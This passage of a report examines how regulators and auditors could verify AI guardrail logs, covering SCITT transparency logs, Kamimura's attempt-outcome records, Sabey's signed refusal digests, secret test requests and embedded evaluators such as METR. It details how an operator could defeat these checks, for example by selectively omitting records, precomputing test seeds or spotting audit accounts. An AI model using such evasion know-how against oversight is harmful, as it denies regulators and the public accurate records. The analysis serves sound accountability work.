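A regulator that kept the old root needs only one more hash to check this. If the operator has removed or changed any of the first eight entries, the hashes won't match.

### Transparency logs and SCITT

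A transparency log is a shared register to which entries can only be added, and it provides proofs of this kind. Companies that issue website certificates, which browsers use to confirm a site's identity, already submit them to such logs so that others can look for certificates that should not exist.

In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a general design called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, also known as RFC 9943, describe it mainly for software. A manufacturer might use it to register a list of the components in a program. For a guardrail, the steps would be:

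1. The AI company writes a statement, such as "request R-58213 was blocked", and signs it with a secret key.
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, preferably one that another organisation runs.
3. The service checks the signature and applies its own registration rules, which are also in the log.
4. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains it.
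5. Anyone who trusts the service's public key can check the receipt, even offline.

If a statement is sensitive, the company can register a hash of it and keep the statement itself.

A receipt proves that the company made a statement, but not that the statement is true. Birkholz and colleagues warn that companies can make false statements, or register some and hold back others. A dishonest service could also show one log to a regulator and a different one to a customer. The regulator and customer could discover this by comparing the roots they received. A company can also make such cheating harder by registering the same statement with several services.

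### One attempt and one outcome

SCITT doesn't specify what an AI company should register. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), motivated by the Grok case, proposes that the AI system record an ATTEMPT when a request arrives, before any safety check begins. The system then records exactly one outcome: DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced content, or ERROR if something broke.

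| Entry | Required fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| All four types | Type, identifier, time, AI system | None |
| ATTEMPT | Hash of the prompt, type of input | Hashes of images or audio, session, hashed user identity, model, policy |
| DENY | Identifier of the attempt | Risk category, score, reason, whether a human reviewer was involved |
| GENERATE | Identifier of the attempt | Hash of the output |
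| ERROR | Identifier of the attempt | Error code and message |

If a company could wait for the result before recording anything, it could log only the requests it handled well. Kamimura has the company register each attempt first, so if it later hides a bad result, the log contains an attempt without an outcome.

The fields are less useful for explaining a failure. A GENERATE entry has no field for a score, so the poisoning message that scored 0.71 would look like any other answered request. No entry has a field for the threshold. Companies can add their own fields, but two companies might add them differently.

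Four types are also too few to describe what guardrails do. A guardrail's block and a model's refusal would both be recorded as DENY, and a flagged request that the model answered would be recorded as an ordinary GENERATE. Anthropic's fallback feature causes a different problem, because a second model can answer a request that a classifier has blocked. That attempt would then have two outcomes, which Kamimura treats as a data error, so the company would have to record the second model's turn as a new attempt.

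### Checking the totals

An auditor can test a set of these records with a short equation:

attempts = denials + generations + errors

If one day's log has 10,000 attempts, 9,400 generations, 550 denials and 48 errors, the outcomes add up to 9,998, so two attempts have no recorded outcome. A human reviewer may still be considering them, a server may have crashed, or the company may be hiding the results. Kamimura wants companies to document how long an outcome normally takes. If that time is an hour and the two attempts are a day old, an auditor can ask about each by its identifier.

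The auditor has to match individual entries as well as totals. If three attempts had no outcome and a fourth had two, the totals for attempts and outcomes would differ by only two, even though three attempts had no outcome.

The equation can also balance when records are missing. Suppose the two late outcomes turn out to be generations, so the log has 10,000 attempts and 10,000 outcomes. If the company then deletes 100 attempts that produced illegal images, along with their outcomes, the log has 9,900 attempts and 9,302 + 550 + 48 = 9,900 outcomes, so the check still passes.

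A transparency log would expose the deletion if the company had already registered the entries. Kamimura suggests that registering once a day is enough for voluntary use, which gives a company hours to remove embarrassing pairs first. For regulated services, Kamimura suggests registering within minutes, and for the strictest use, within seconds.

Neither check can detect a request that the company never recorded. If some traffic went through a server with the logger turned off, there would be no recorded attempt to match and no record to delete. Kamimura acknowledges this. Remote attestation can show which software a server is running, but not that every request passed through that software.

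The proposal is an individual draft, version 04 of October 24, 2026, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Kamimura's organisation has published a trial version of the software, but nobody has yet assessed it against the draft, and Kamimura knows of no implementation by anyone else. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted such records as evidence.

### A log without prompts

Kamimura's draft forbids storing the original prompt, so that the log doesn't become a collection of harmful material. This also protects people who ask about private matters, although someone who steals the log can still guess a prompt and check it against the stored hashes.

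The ban makes it impossible to judge whether a decision was right. The company that blocked 3,000 trivial requests would have an attempt, a denial and a valid receipt for each one, and its totals would balance. An auditor with only hashes couldn't tell a mild swear word from a request for a bomb unless the company had filled in the optional category honestly.

In the Grok case, a complete log of this kind would have shown how many images Grok made and how many requests it refused, but not how many of the images were sexualised. An investigator with one of the public images could have looked for its hash among the outputs. But the hash field is optional, and a website that resized or compressed the image would have changed its hash.

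A company could instead keep the prompts in separate, restricted storage for a limited time, say 30 days, and register only the hashes. This would keep harmful material out of the log, though the wording of the ban may not allow it. The auditor would choose 100 denials at random, ask for those prompts and hash each one. If a hash didn't match the registered one, the company must have changed the prompt. In the example, 3,000 of the 3,600 blocked requests were trivial, so the auditor would expect about 83 of the 100 to be trivial.

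### Signed results of scheduled attacks

*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), another individual draft, proposes recording test attacks instead of real requests. An operator regularly attacks its own system and publishes the signed results in a file called a refusal digest. Sabey designed the digest for software that controls what AI agents may do, such as which agent can take over another's authority.

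The attacks come from a published list. For each one, the digest gives the rule that should stop it, the exact error message, the complete log of the attempt, and the events the log would contain if the attack had worked. In Sabey's example, an attacker tries to change a rule illegally. If the attack had worked, the log would contain an event called "AmendmentRatified", so a reader can check that it is absent.

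A digest can also contain a failed defence, marked "unexpected_pass". The signature is still valid, because it shows only that nobody has altered the results. Readers therefore have to check separately that the system refused every attack.

An operator could run the tests once, get a perfect result and publish it every week. To prevent this, each run uses a new seed, a 32-byte number from which the software calculates the identifiers in the test and the order of some steps. A reader who repeats the calculation will find that last week's log doesn't match this week's seed.

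However, the operator chooses the seed. It could pick 52 seeds in January, run every test in one afternoon and publish one result a week. Sabey recommends calculating each seed from the previous digest, but an operator could produce that whole series in an afternoon too. A transparency service can prove that a digest existed by a certain date, which exposes a digest backdated after an incident, but it can't prove that the test was recent. An auditor could prevent this by choosing the seed on the day of the test.

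A more serious weakness is that the operator runs the attacks and signs the results itself. Sabey acknowledges that nothing in the digest links the tested system to the one customers use, so an operator could test a strict system and sell a lenient one. A later version of the scheme may let an independent tester run the attacks and add a second signature.

The attacks never change in substance, so that readers always know what the operator tested. This works well for testing a fixed rule about who may do what, but much less well for testing a classifier, which can learn a public test set and still miss new wording.

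### What 150 secret requests can show

An outside auditor can avoid the operator's own tests by sending requests from accounts that look like ordinary customers. The auditor writes down the time, text and answer for each request, and later looks for all of them in the operator's log. If the operator has omitted 2% of its records at random, each test has a 98% chance of being there. The chance that at least one of 150 is missing is

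1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95

| Share of records omitted | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all 150 tests are in the log, the auditor can be fairly confident that random omissions affect less than about 2% of records. On a service with a million requests a day, almost 20,000 records could still be missing every day.

The operator has to hand over its log, or register it, before it learns which requests were tests. If the auditor first asked whether the log contained the 150 test requests, the operator could add any that were missing. The auditor should also compare the logged outcomes with what the testers received. If a tester received an image but the log records DENY, the record is false even though no entry is missing.

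METR's researchers similarly checked their set of Hugging Face transcripts against the agents' message board, which served the same purpose as the auditor's notes.

### How the secret test can fail

The 95% figure assumes random omissions, but a dishonest operator would choose which records to omit. Suppose 4% of the requests to an image generator produce forbidden pictures, and the company omits half of those records. That is 2% of all records, but an auditor who sent 150 harmless test requests would find a record of every one. If six of the tests had produced forbidden pictures, the chance that at least one of their records was missing would be 1 − 0.5^6, or about 98%. The auditor therefore needs some tests that get past the guardrail.

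Such tests can be illegal. Ofcom points out that, from February 6, 2026, UK law also bans creating or requesting intimate images of people without their consent. An auditor could use photographs of consenting adults, but possessing sexual images of children is a crime even if an AI made them. Testing whether a guardrail blocks those images would require special legal permission.

The operator may also recognise the tests. If all 150 came from one new account or from a regulator's network address, it could take care to log those requests perfectly. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), which the regulator keeps updating, announced that its researchers would test X and Grok on X in February and March 2026 using Ofcom-managed accounts. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates that announcement to February 17, so X knew roughly when to expect the tests.

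For research starting in summer 2026, Ofcom planned to use accounts "not attributable to Ofcom" where necessary, on a small number of unnamed platforms. Its notice describes this as a way to see how the platforms work in practice, and does not mention comparing the results with the platforms' logs. Ofcom could make that comparison, because it can legally demand the logs in an investigation.

A missing record doesn't prove dishonesty either. A server fault might wipe out an hour of records, so an auditor who sent every test in the same hour could find all of their records missing or none. Spreading the tests over several weeks makes the result more reliable.

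An auditor can learn more from which records are missing than from how many. Suppose the log contains all 140 harmless tests but lacks four of the ten that produced forbidden pictures. If four records were lost at random, the chance that all four would come from those ten is about 1 in 96,000. The cause could still be innocent, such as a fault that affects only large images, and the auditor could test for that by sending large harmless images.

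### Evaluators inside the companies

A few evaluators can now see much more than an ordinary outsider. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that they have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

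OpenAI followed in November with an announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

It is unclear whether either company's arrangement includes guardrail records. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that embedded evaluators should verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. Checking whether a guardrail blocks what the company claims would fit that description, but so would many other tasks the six people could do.

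Evaluators who see the records may not be able to publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not about guardrails. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An evaluator reporting on guardrails under the same terms might conclude that the records were complete but leave out the counts.

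Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. The last objection matters most here, since a company with something to hide in its logs could withdraw access before anyone checked them. Ofcom's legal powers don't depend on a company's goodwill.

Evaluators inside a company could look for requests missing from the guardrail log by comparing it with records the company keeps for other reasons, such as customers' bills and the number of requests reaching its servers. If the servers received 10,300 requests and the log contains 10,000 attempts, 300 requests are unaccounted for. Some may be automatic retries, which the evaluators could check using the requests' identifiers. They could also send secret test requests and look for them in the original log themselves, rather than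 in a copy prepared by the company.
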